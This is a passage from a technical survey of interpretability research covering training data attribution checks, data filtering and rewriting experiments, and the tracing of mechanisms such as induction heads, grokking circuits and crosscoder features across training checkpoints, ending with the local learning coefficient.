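The most direct check is to delete the top-ranked examples, retrain, and measure the behaviour again. The analyst also needs a comparison model trained with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed, because removing any data can change a model. If the behaviour weakens clearly more than in the comparison model, the deleted group mattered, though not necessarily every example in it. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the ranking may be wrong or the remaining data may have been enough to produce the same behaviour.

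### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score tests the scores given to all the training examples, including the low-ranked ones. The analyst trains many models on random subsets of the data and predicts each model's loss on the query by adding up the scores of the examples left out of its subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, usually averaged over many queries.

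In the earlier example with the training numbers 1, 2 and 6, the influence formula correctly predicts that the loss is highest for the model trained without 6, then for the one without 2, then for the one without 1. The correlation is perfect even though the formula underestimates every effect, because the score measures only whether the order is right. The score is also weak evidence about the effect of removing every document on a subject, since a random half of the data would still contain about half of those documents.

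Correlations from different studies are hard to compare because "retraining" can mean different things. Deng and colleagues, for example, left each example out of only one update. AdamW-influence's scores correlated with the results of this retraining at 0.84 for GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate, but at only 0.28 for Llama 3.2-1B at the highest. The method's errors add up over later updates, so in small image classifiers it ranked examples from late in training more accurately than early ones. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the method's error on each example without retraining, and these estimates correlated with the true errors at 0.83 to 0.89.

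### Extra training on the top examples

The tail-patch check takes the finished model, trains it for one step on the top $k$ examples, and measures how much the probability of the query changes. Berdoz and colleagues used the absolute version:

$$\tau_k = \frac{|p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}|}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

A rise from 0.2 to 0.3 and a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 both give a score of 50 per cent. In a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, the top 20 examples from the paper's own method scored 77 per cent, keyword search scored 68 per cent and random examples scored 9 per cent. TrackStar scored 10 per cent, but it was run without its correction for directions common to all queries. In a model trained on novels and other old books, random examples scored over 40 per cent, so the scores mean little without a random baseline.

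This check measures how training on the examples would change the model now, which may differ from how they changed it during its original training. Training on a passage that closely resembles the query will usually raise the query's probability, whether or not the model learned from that passage then. The check also favours gradient similarity, because that method estimates the effect of this kind of training step.

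Berdoz and colleagues checked their tail-patch results by retraining without the top 20, 50 or 100 examples. Removing the examples chosen by their method raised the loss most, which agreed with the tail-patch scores. They ran this check for only four generated sentences.

### Retrieving known supporting documents

An analyst who already knows which documents state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland can check whether they appear near the top of the list without retraining the model. The standard baseline is BM25, a keyword search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

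Influence methods have a poor record on this check. Sindlinger and colleagues summarise the earlier results. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) taught a language model new facts and found that BM25 traced them better than TracIn did. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar also retrieved fewer documents stating the fact than BM25 did. Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and documents supporting the fact reached the top 500 in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

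However, as with OLMoTrace's matches, a document that states a fact may have had no influence on the model, which may instead have been influenced by documents that don't state it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) notes that fact tracing often finds examples that only strengthen the model's priors about the people, places or relations involved.

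Attribution methods that agree may share the same error, so agreement can't replace these checks. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compares 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. For pairs of random documents, it uses one method's scores to predict which document another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only between methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients. Between methods that use different kinds, it exceeded 65 per cent only when keyword methods were paired with methods that compare text embeddings (vectors from a separate model). The predictor can also learn to reverse a ranking, so high accuracy doesn't mean two methods rank documents the same way.

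### Filtering a property out of the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues designed a stronger version of the retrieval check by first establishing that a set of sentences caused the behaviour. They did this as follows:

1. Find all the sentences with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun, and separate them from the rest of the corpus.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another without those sentences.
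3. Keep only the test questions that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. Rank the training sentences by their influence on those questions, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

They trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, and two more on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They tested three influence approximations: gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC.

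The linguistic tests measure whether the model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. They cover "there" with quantifiers ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars"), word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"), reflexive pronouns, and negative polarity items, which are words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation. In the factual tests, the model must pick the right answer from 5 to 60 candidates, and a fact counts as learned only if the model gets it right in three different wordings. The table gives the results for the largest models, with precision from the best of the three methods.

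| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered | Top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% |
| Question word order (wh-islands) | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | at most 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

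K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. The best result is based on few questions. The filtered model still got 91 per cent of the "there" sentences right, so only 68 to 87 of the 1,000 pairs can have passed the third step.

BM25 scored 100 per cent on reflexive pronouns, but this was an easy test for it. All the methods used the contrast between correct and incorrect sentences, so BM25 only had to find sentences containing "himself" rather than "herself". It matched the best influence method on question word order and did worse on the other properties.

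Using only the correct sentence gave similar rankings for "there", question word order and facts. It wasn't enough for reflexives and negative polarity items, so for those two the precision in the table is higher than an analyst studying an ordinary output would get.

### Partial evidence

Most of the top-ranked sentences without the target property were still related to it. For "the boy hurt himself", a related sentence might be "the boy hurt his knee", which also links a pronoun to an earlier noun. For negative polarity items, it might be an ordinary negation. Among the top ten sentences for facts in the Wikipedia model, ranked by K-FAC, 66 per cent mentioned only one of the two entities (Paris but not France, for example) and 19 per cent mentioned both. Others contained only the relation, such as "capital of", or gave it for a different country.

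Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that influence functions find relevant data, but that much of it supports the behaviour indirectly. This is plausible because sentences that mention only Paris are far more common than sentences that mention Paris and France, and they could teach a model that "Paris" is a likely answer to questions about cities. When many sentences state the same fact, a correct influence score for any one of them could also be low.

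But the experiment shows only that the sentences with the full property mattered as a group. In the grammatical tests, the model trained on the filtered data still saw the partial evidence but got the questions wrong, so that evidence was not enough on its own. To find out whether it helped at all, researchers would have to remove it too and retrain.

The grammatical filters missed some sentences, which may be why filtering had so little effect on "there". The experiment also used small models of one architecture, each trained with a single random seed. Larger models may rely more on indirect evidence. For reflexives, the share of top sentences with the exact property was highest in the models trained on the least text.

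### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting influential examples

Two studies from 2026 tested whether changing the top-ranked examples changes a model's behaviour. Both looked at supervised fine-tuning, where developers train a model on example instructions and responses. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The target behaviour was declining to answer questions that have no known answer or assume something false. They used EK-FAC to find the 2.5 per cent of examples that should most help this behaviour and the 2.5 per cent that should most harm it. They then retrained the models with those examples deleted, counted twice, or given new responses.

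Deleting or double-counting the named examples had weak effects, which weren't reliably larger than those of doing the same to random examples and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Increasing the named examples' weight further produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting their responses to decline to answer strengthened the behaviour consistently, and rewriting them to answer anyway weakened it. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

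They got a similar result for refusing dangerous requests. The table shows the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, where a higher score means safer behavior. The model scored 0.841 after the unmodified fine-tuning.

| Change | Supposedly helpful examples | Supposedly harmful examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
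| Count twice | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Counting the supposedly helpful examples twice made the model less safe, and doing the same with the supposedly harmful ones made it safer. Rewriting the responses in the helpful examples to comply had by far the largest effect. The influence scores seem to have identified good places to intervene, but this isn't evidence that the original responses caused the behaviour. Luo and colleagues point out that a rewritten response has a different gradient, so the original's influence score doesn't predict its effect.

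In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) removed far more data. They fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including using bold text, giving both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples using EK-FAC, probes, activation comparisons and a language model that read each example. Removing the top 10 or 25 per cent was generally no more effective than removing random examples, except for the behaviour of refusing harmful requests. Adding the top-ranked refusal examples to a dataset of only coding problems also brought refusals back, which is better evidence of cause than removal alone.

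The methods did better in a test with a known cause. The dataset contained 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which lead a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and 6,000 harmless conversations. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 18.7 per cent of the time. Each method then removed 6,000 examples:

| Method | Risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
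| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

EK-FAC barely beat random removal, although it used the most GPU time of any method. The judge had an advantage here because risky financial advice is easy to recognise by reading.

The other behaviours may have been hard to remove because the model had learned them before fine-tuning began. An earlier stage of OLMo-3's training included a dataset that its developers reused for fine-tuning. When Rosser and Lee started from a checkpoint before that earlier stage, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. So even when filtering the fine-tuning data fails to remove a behaviour, particular documents may have taught it earlier.

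### Retraining is random

Random choices in training, such as the order of the data, can change a model's loss on a query much more than removing one example does. Suppose the query loss has a standard deviation of 0.02 across runs, and removing one document raises it by 0.0001 on average. The standard error of the difference between two averages of $r$ runs each is $0.02\sqrt{2/r}$. To make the effect twice the standard error, the analyst would need about 320,000 runs with the document and as many without it.

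If we compare only one training run that includes the document with one that leaves it out, the document could easily appear either helpful or harmful. So removing a single example may have no stable effect for an influence function to predict. Sindlinger and colleagues cite this instability as one reason to question leave-one-out as a target.

One response is to keep everything else about the training run the same. Luo and colleagues kept the data in the same order across runs, and MAGIC and AdamW-influence also describe one particular run. This removes much of the noise, but the result may only hold for that run. An auditor asking whether a developer should have excluded a document needs to know the document's average effect over many possible runs. The other response is to remove larger groups of examples, whose effects are easier to distinguish from the noise.

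### Examples act in groups

The effect of removing a group of training examples can be very different from the sum of the individual effects. Suppose a model can learn a fact from either of two documents, and its loss rises by 2 if it never learns the fact. Removing either document alone changes nothing, so the individual effects add up to 0, but removing both raises the loss by 2. If the model instead needs both documents to learn the fact, removing either one raises the loss by 2. The individual effects then add up to 4, but removing both still raises the loss by only 2.

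Matlin and colleagues make the same point about summed scores. They also distinguish between removing a document, slightly changing its weight and replacing part of the data mixture, because an estimate for one change doesn't apply to the others.

Redundant examples could explain many of the failed removals. If 5,000 fine-tuning examples encourage a model to present both sides of an argument, the model may still learn to do this after an analyst removes the 2,500 with the highest scores. Filtering by property is a stronger test than deleting a ranked list because it is meant to remove every example that could teach the behaviour directly, but the analyst needs to know which property to look for.

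Whole documents can also be the wrong unit to score and remove. Matlin and colleagues discuss a 2025 study in which Coalson and colleagues traced a small Pythia model's toxic outputs to its training data. Removing the most influential 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10 per cent. Removing half reduced it by a third, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The document scores combined the influence of toxic passages, common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Penalising the model for predicting targeted tokens, about 2 per cent of the total, reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little general damage to the model. Penalising is a stronger intervention than deletion, however, which may explain part of the improvement.

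### Traits from unrelated data

A model can also acquire a trait from data that never mentions it, which Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025. This can mislead any check that relies on reading the top-ranked documents, because a correct ranking could consist entirely of documents that look irrelevant. BM25 and a language model judge would also miss these documents, since both rely on what the text says.

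Rosser and Lee found something similar in ordinary fine-tuning data. They trained OLMo-3 only on coding problems, and the model still began to give both sides of arguments and to lean liberal in its answers. To a lesser extent, it also began to use bold text and validate feelings, but it didn't refuse more often. Rosser and Lee suggest that the coding data may teach these habits in a way readers can't see, or that it may switch on an assistant persona the model had already learned, along with all of that persona's habits.

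They lean towards the second explanation, and some of their evidence supports it. Starting the original model's reasoning with "Okay" produced several of the behaviours without any fine-tuning. If this explanation is right, the coding problems caused the behaviour to appear, but the model had learned it from other data. Removing examples from the fine-tuning set can't show whether they taught the model the behaviour or only made it appear, so the analyst also has to test the model from before fine-tuning.

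### Copied or generalised

Nobody can tell from the finished model alone whether it copied an answer from its training data or generalised from related examples. Probe results and circuits may look the same in both cases.

Filtering the training data and retraining the model gives some evidence about this. The Wikipedia model in Sindlinger and colleagues' study knew roughly 660 of the facts with enough support in its training data. They removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both entities in a fact, and sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was fairly rare. The retrained model no longer knew 261 of those facts, or about 40 per cent. It must have learned the rest from sentences the filter missed or from less direct evidence, unless it guessed well. Christoph and colleagues (2025) found that models recalled facts whose two entities never appeared together, and attributed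 this to expectations about likely answers and to transfer from related facts.

The evidence on grammar is mixed. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus, and the models still learned the pattern, apparently from related constructions. Oba and colleagues (2024) added invented words to the training text. Their models learned how to use a word when the text showed the pattern directly, but not when they had to infer it from other sentences. Some of the apparent generalisation in models trained on filtered text could therefore come from direct examples that the filter missed.

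## Following a mechanism across training checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. By comparing checkpoints, researchers can learn in what order the model's mechanisms formed and which ones it used for a while and then lost. Researchers can also restart training from an early checkpoint, stop a mechanism from forming, and see whether a later ability still appears.

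### Tracing when a mechanism forms

The analysis has four steps:

1. Choose the models and checkpoints.
2. Choose a quantity that measures the mechanism itself.
3. Find the point in training where that quantity starts to rise quickly.
4. Train again with the mechanism blocked, delayed or encouraged, and compare the results.

Most researchers use open models with many published checkpoints. Each Pythia model has 154, from the random starting weights at step 0 to step 143,000, including 20 before step 10,000. OLMo-1B has checkpoints up to 3 trillion tokens, and BLOOM-1B is useful for studying several languages. Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, recommend starting with a small model such as Pythia-160M, spacing checkpoints logarithmically (for example, at steps 1, 2, 4 and 8), and running slower analyses only around important changes.

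For the second step, a previous-token head can be measured by the share of its attention that goes to the preceding token. Training loss is a poor choice for this step because it averages over every kind of prediction.

For the third step, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, look for the sharpest upward bend in the measure $f$:

$$\mathrm{break}(f,\Delta)=\arg\max_t\;[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

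Suppose a head scores 0.10, 0.11, 0.13, 0.35 and 0.40 at steps 10,000, 15,000, 20,000, 25,000 and 30,000. With $\Delta$ at 5,000 steps, the formula gives 0.01 at step 15,000, 0.20 at step 20,000 and −0.17 at step 25,000, so the break is at step 20,000. With only the first and last checkpoints, the analyst would have to draw a straight line between them and would miss the break.

The fourth step often uses what Barez and colleagues call a forked-run experiment, which continues training from one checkpoint in two or more ways that differ in a single factor. Frankle and colleagues (2020) varied only the random noise in training. Runs that split early could end in low-loss regions separated by higher loss on the straight line between their weights, while runs that split later usually ended in the same region. An experimenter who splits a run early needs several runs for each condition, because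 chance alone can produce different solutions.

### Induction heads

Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later repeats "Marie". At the second "Marie", an induction head attends to "Curie" because it followed the first "Marie", and makes "Curie" more likely as the next word. The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at "Curie" that the preceding word was "Marie".

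Olsson and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) compared the formation of induction heads with in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss was on late tokens than on early ones. Induction heads formed abruptly early in training, and in-context learning improved sharply over the same period.

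Anything else that formed in that period would match the timing equally well, so the team also changed the architecture to include information from the preceding token in each attention key, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. In-context learning then improved earlier in training, and one-layer models, which normally can't form induction heads, showed the same improvement. This is good evidence for small models, but the team also claimed that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning in large models.

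Later ablations give that claim some support. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the outputs of all the induction heads to zero in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On artificial token sequences, the two smaller models then performed no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

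Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that some induction heads later turn into function vector heads, which represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. As training continues, learning from a few examples comes to depend mainly on function vector heads. An analyst who studied only the early jump would wrongly conclude that induction heads are mainly responsible for this learning in the finished model.

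In-context learning can also be temporary. Chan and colleagues (2022) found that transformers trained on synthetic data learned in context only when items came in clusters and many classes were rare. Singh and colleagues (2023) found that in such settings this ability could later fade as the model stored the answers in its weights, even while the training loss was still falling. Someone who examined only the last checkpoint would have no reason to think the model had ever learned from context.

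The training data also affects when induction heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that longer contexts slow their emergence, and suggests that clustering may help them form by bringing related items closer together. When they form in one model is therefore a poor guide to when they will form in a model trained on different text.

### Grokking

Grokking is a delayed jump in generalisation. A network gets its training examples right early on but fails on new examples for much longer, then suddenly gets those right too. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in small transformers that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. They first reverse-engineered the finished network, then used what they found to examine checkpoints from earlier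 in training.

The network turns addition into rotation around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is an angle of 270 degrees and 5 is an angle of 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network computes the combined angle with trigonometric identities such as

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

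and gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$. With one full turn per 12 hours, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, but 1 and 3 come close at 0.87. Adding a second wave that turns five times as fast raises the correct answer's total to 2, while no other answer scores more than 1. Networks that use several frequencies can therefore separate the right answer clearly.

Knowing which frequencies the final network used, the team could measure the loss with only those frequencies kept, and again with only those frequencies removed. These are progress measures, quantities that change gradually while the outward behaviour seems stuck. They divided training into three phases:

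- **Memorisation:** the network learns the training examples individually.
- **Circuit formation:** the rotation mechanism grows stronger, although accuracy on new examples is still poor.
- **Cleanup:** the network loses the memorising components, and accuracy on new examples jumps.

So the jump in test accuracy comes well after the general method starts to form. During circuit formation, the network is both memorising and generalising.

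The main limitation is that the measures required a full understanding of the finished network, so they can explain a jump afterwards but could not have been used to predict it during the first training run. *200 COP in MI: Analysing Training Dynamics*, a post from the same research effort, says there is still a lot of room to verify the general lessons. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that researchers soon found grokking in deep networks other than transformers, although some had suspected that it occurred only in transformers.

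### Syntactic attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues studied BERT, a masked language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. One head might link "red" to "car" in "a red car". The team used the heads' attention to guess which word each word modifies and scored the guesses on 1,000 annotated newspaper documents.

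In all three runs, which used different random seeds, this score jumped at the start of a steep fall in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Accuracy on BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, rose sharply later in the same fall, so the internal structure came before the grammatical ability.

To test whether the structure mattered, they trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

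$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

The sum runs over grammatically linked pairs of words, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words in a pair. A positive $\lambda$ discourages this attention, and a negative $\lambda$ encourages it. The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE measures performance on a set of language tasks after fine-tuning.

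| Training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure lowered the grammar score to 0.67. This was not just because the model was worse in general, since the model with the structure encouraged had a much higher loss but kept its full grammar score. The paper's abstract calls the structure "necessary" for grammatical capabilities, but that is too strong because 0.67 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of the required information.

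Briefly suppressing the structure improved the loss slightly, but the improvement was no longer significant after longer training. The team thinks the delay gave a competing strategy time to develop. When suppression lasted much longer, the usual jump in syntactic attention never happened, even after they removed the penalty. The worst time to remove it was around step 6,000, while the competing strategy was forming. Removing it then made the model worse on every measure.

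Comparing finished models would not have revealed this, because the strength of the syntactic attention did not correlate with the models' abilities across random seeds. Switching off a head in a finished model would not show whether the model needed that head to learn the task. Other components may have adapted to a head that no longer does anything useful, so the model may fail without it.

### Dictionaries shared across checkpoints

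Researchers can follow a known attention head with a simple score, but they can't follow a learned feature as easily. The same property may lie along different directions at different checkpoints, and separately trained sparse autoencoders have no common numbering. A crosscoder addresses this by training one sparse code for several checkpoints:

$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^{c}\,a^c(x)+b\Big),\qquad \hat a^c(x)=W_{\text{dec}}^{c}f(x)+b^c$$

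Here $a^c(x)$ is the activation at checkpoint $c$, and $\sigma$ sets most entries of the shared code $f$ to zero. Each checkpoint has its own decoder $W_{\text{dec}}^{c}$, so a feature can change direction from one checkpoint to the next. The length of a feature's decoder vector at a checkpoint shows how strongly the feature is present there. A feature whose decoder vectors have lengths 0, 0.1 and 0.9 at three successive checkpoints formed mainly between the second and third.

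In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints that included all 20 before step 10,000. Some features already existed in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, when feature directions also became nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones. Before then, the models had mainly learned how often single words and pairs of words occur.

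In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the fact that induction heads depend on previous-token heads, but the wide range for induction features suggests that models keep adding them long after the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues described.

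More complex features tended to form later, but the correlation was only 0.31, based on a language model's ratings of the complexity of 100 features. Most of the features that formed during training were present in over 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints. That is a high share, because a feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be present in only 21 of them (66 per cent).

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used far fewer checkpoints but asked which features affected a particular ability. They chose four checkpoints each from Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B, at points where accuracy or activations changed markedly, and compared them two or three at a time. Pythia's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90 per cent at 4 billion. Step 1,000, at about 2 billion tokens, falls within this rise,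 so the main change happened at roughly the same time in both studies.

For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would hurt the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the size of each checkpoint's effect by the total:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_{i}^{c}=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

Effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and so do effects of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001. The formula also ignores the sign, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts by the same amount at another looks equally important at both. An analyst should therefore report the original effects as well.

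After 1 billion training tokens, Pythia relied on features for particular strings, such as the ending "-ans". By 4 billion, it had a feature for plural nouns that describe people, and by 286 billion it had one for nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance". Many features mattered mainly at 4 billion or mainly at 286 billion tokens, but accuracy barely changed between those checkpoints, so tracking accuracy alone would have missed this development. The role of one feature, for the singular noun "woman", shrank and then partly recovered, with scores of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 at the three checkpoints.

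Early in training, BLOOM's features were often specific to one language. Many later features worked across several languages, but Hindi and Arabic still shared few features with the others, and most of the features Hindi did share were for punctuation and brackets.

Training a crosscoder on three checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. Memory and compute grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, so researchers have to choose between many checkpoints and large models.

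### Pretraining data and post-training

Researchers have also changed the training data to test what an ability depends on. Barez and colleagues describe an unusually large example, in which O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with different filtering. The filtering removed knowledge that the researchers used as a stand-in for dangerous biological capabilities. The result shows that the ability depended on the data that was filtered out, but not which mechanism produced the ability or when that mechanism formed.

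Studies of post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, often compare only the model before and the model after. Features that have only changed direction between the two can then look new. Intermediate checkpoints help here. For example, Rosser and Lee used an earlier OLMo-3 checkpoint to find signs that the model had learned some behaviours before fine-tuning.

### False jumps, seeds and changing features

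A sudden jump can come from how researchers score the model. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if the model gets ten tokens in a row right. If its accuracy on each token rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, its score goes from 0.001 to 0.03 to 0.35, which looks like a sudden new ability. Chen and colleagues checked for this in BERT by using continuous measures and by plotting them against the size of the weights instead of the number of steps, and they still found the jumps.

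Averaging the loss over all examples can cause the opposite error. Kangaslahti and colleagues found that a smooth loss curve can hide sudden improvements in particular skills, which become visible when researchers split the loss by type of example.

Different seeds can also produce different mechanisms. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) found that representations, and when they form, are mostly consistent across seeds. But Rivière and Trott (2025) found that the heads most important for telling word senses apart were in different layers depending on the seed. Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that, near the point where an ability emerges, runs could split into groups that generalise differently. Averaging across such groups would give a description that fits none of the runs.

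Tigges and colleagues (2024) found that an algorithm can persist within a training run while the components that carry it out change. An analyst who tracks only one head could conclude that the mechanism disappeared when it had moved to another head. It is safer to search for the mechanism again at each checkpoint.

Crosscoders reduce this problem but don't remove it. Ge and colleagues occasionally saw one concept split across several similar features, which could make a continuous development look like one feature disappearing and another forming. They argue that the training objective discourages the opposite error, merging unrelated features.

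A crosscoder or sparse autoencoder can find plausible features even in an untrained network, so the checkpoint at step 0 is a useful control. If a feature is just as clear there, its presence in the final model is weak evidence that training created it.

### Whether interpretability needs training history

In *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for this kind of research. They object to studying and correcting models only after training, and argue that a scientific theory should explain why training produces a behaviour. They would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training ends, redirect training that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. Researchers can already predict the loss fairly well, but not most abilities or biases.

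One of the position paper's examples is neurons that respond to a single class of image. These once looked promising for interpretability because they were easy to label. Leavitt and Morcos (2021) found that such selectivity could harm performance, and Ranadive and colleagues (2023) traced it to an early stage of training. It would have been hard to discover from the finished network that the neurons were left over from that stage. Naomi Saphra, a co-author of the position paper, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that biologists need to know an organism's evolutionary history for the same reason.

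Most developers of leading models don't release checkpoints, so outside researchers must work with small open models or train their own. The developers could do this research themselves. Outside researchers have to show that a finding holds across several open model families before applying it to a closed model, and even then they can't check when the closed model's mechanism formed.

An analyst can also know how a mechanism formed without knowing how it works now. For example, some induction heads became function vector heads, so their early role doesn't describe their later one. Training history can show when tests on the finished model might mislead, such as when a component is a leftover that other parts of the network have come to depend on, but Biderman and colleagues don't claim that it can replace those tests. To explain a model's present behaviour, an analyst still has to intervene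 on its final weights or activations.

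## Measuring structural change with the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a single number that measures how tightly the loss constrains a model's weights near a checkpoint. Unlike the progress measures that Nanda and colleagues used for grokking, it doesn't require researchers to understand the finished network first. Researchers track it over training to find out when the model's internal structure may have changed, including at times when the loss curve shows nothing unusual.

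The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weight settings compute the same function.

### Why counting parameters misstates complexity

If a model with weights $a$ and $b$ outputs $abx$ for the input $x$, and the right answer is always $6x$, then any pair of weights with a product of 6 works, such as 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. The model has two parameters, but the data constrain only their product. The query and key matrices of an attention head have the same kind of freedom. The amount of freedom can change during training, even though the number of parameters stays the same.

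To measure what the data do constrain, choose a small tolerance $\epsilon$ and find the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of all nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the trained model's. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\big)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. The multiplicity $m$ is usually a minor correction, and at $m=1$ the logarithm disappears.

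With a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the loss stays below $\epsilon$ when $w$ is between $-\sqrt\epsilon$ and $\sqrt\epsilon$. The volume is the length of this interval, $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. With a loss of $w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. At a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the weight can move by 0.01 in either direction under the first loss and by 0.1 under the second. Making the tolerance 16 times smaller shortens the first interval by a factor of 4 and the second by a factor of 2.

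A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes 0 to the LLC. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, a model with $d$ weights has an LLC of $d/2$, and each free or flatter direction lowers that value. In the two-weight model, the acceptable settings form a narrow strip along the curve $ab=6$, with a width proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$. The LLC is therefore 1/2, the same as for a model with one weight.

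Second derivatives alone can't determine the LLC. They are zero both at the minimum of $w^4$ and for a weight that the network ignores, but the LLC is 1/4 in the first case and 0 in the second.

### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can compute this volume directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues (2025) estimate the LLC by shaking the weights at random, while gradients pull them back towards low loss, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. They sample weights from the distribution

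$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

where $w^*$ is the checkpoint, $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples, $\beta$ is the inverse temperature and $\gamma$ is the strength of localisation, which keeps the samples near the checkpoint. The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD):

1. Start at the checkpoint and record the loss.
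2. Take a small gradient step with added noise, $w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{2}\left[n\beta\nabla L(w) + \gamma(w-w^*)\right] + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi$ is random noise with variance 1 for each weight.
3. Repeat many times, discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest.
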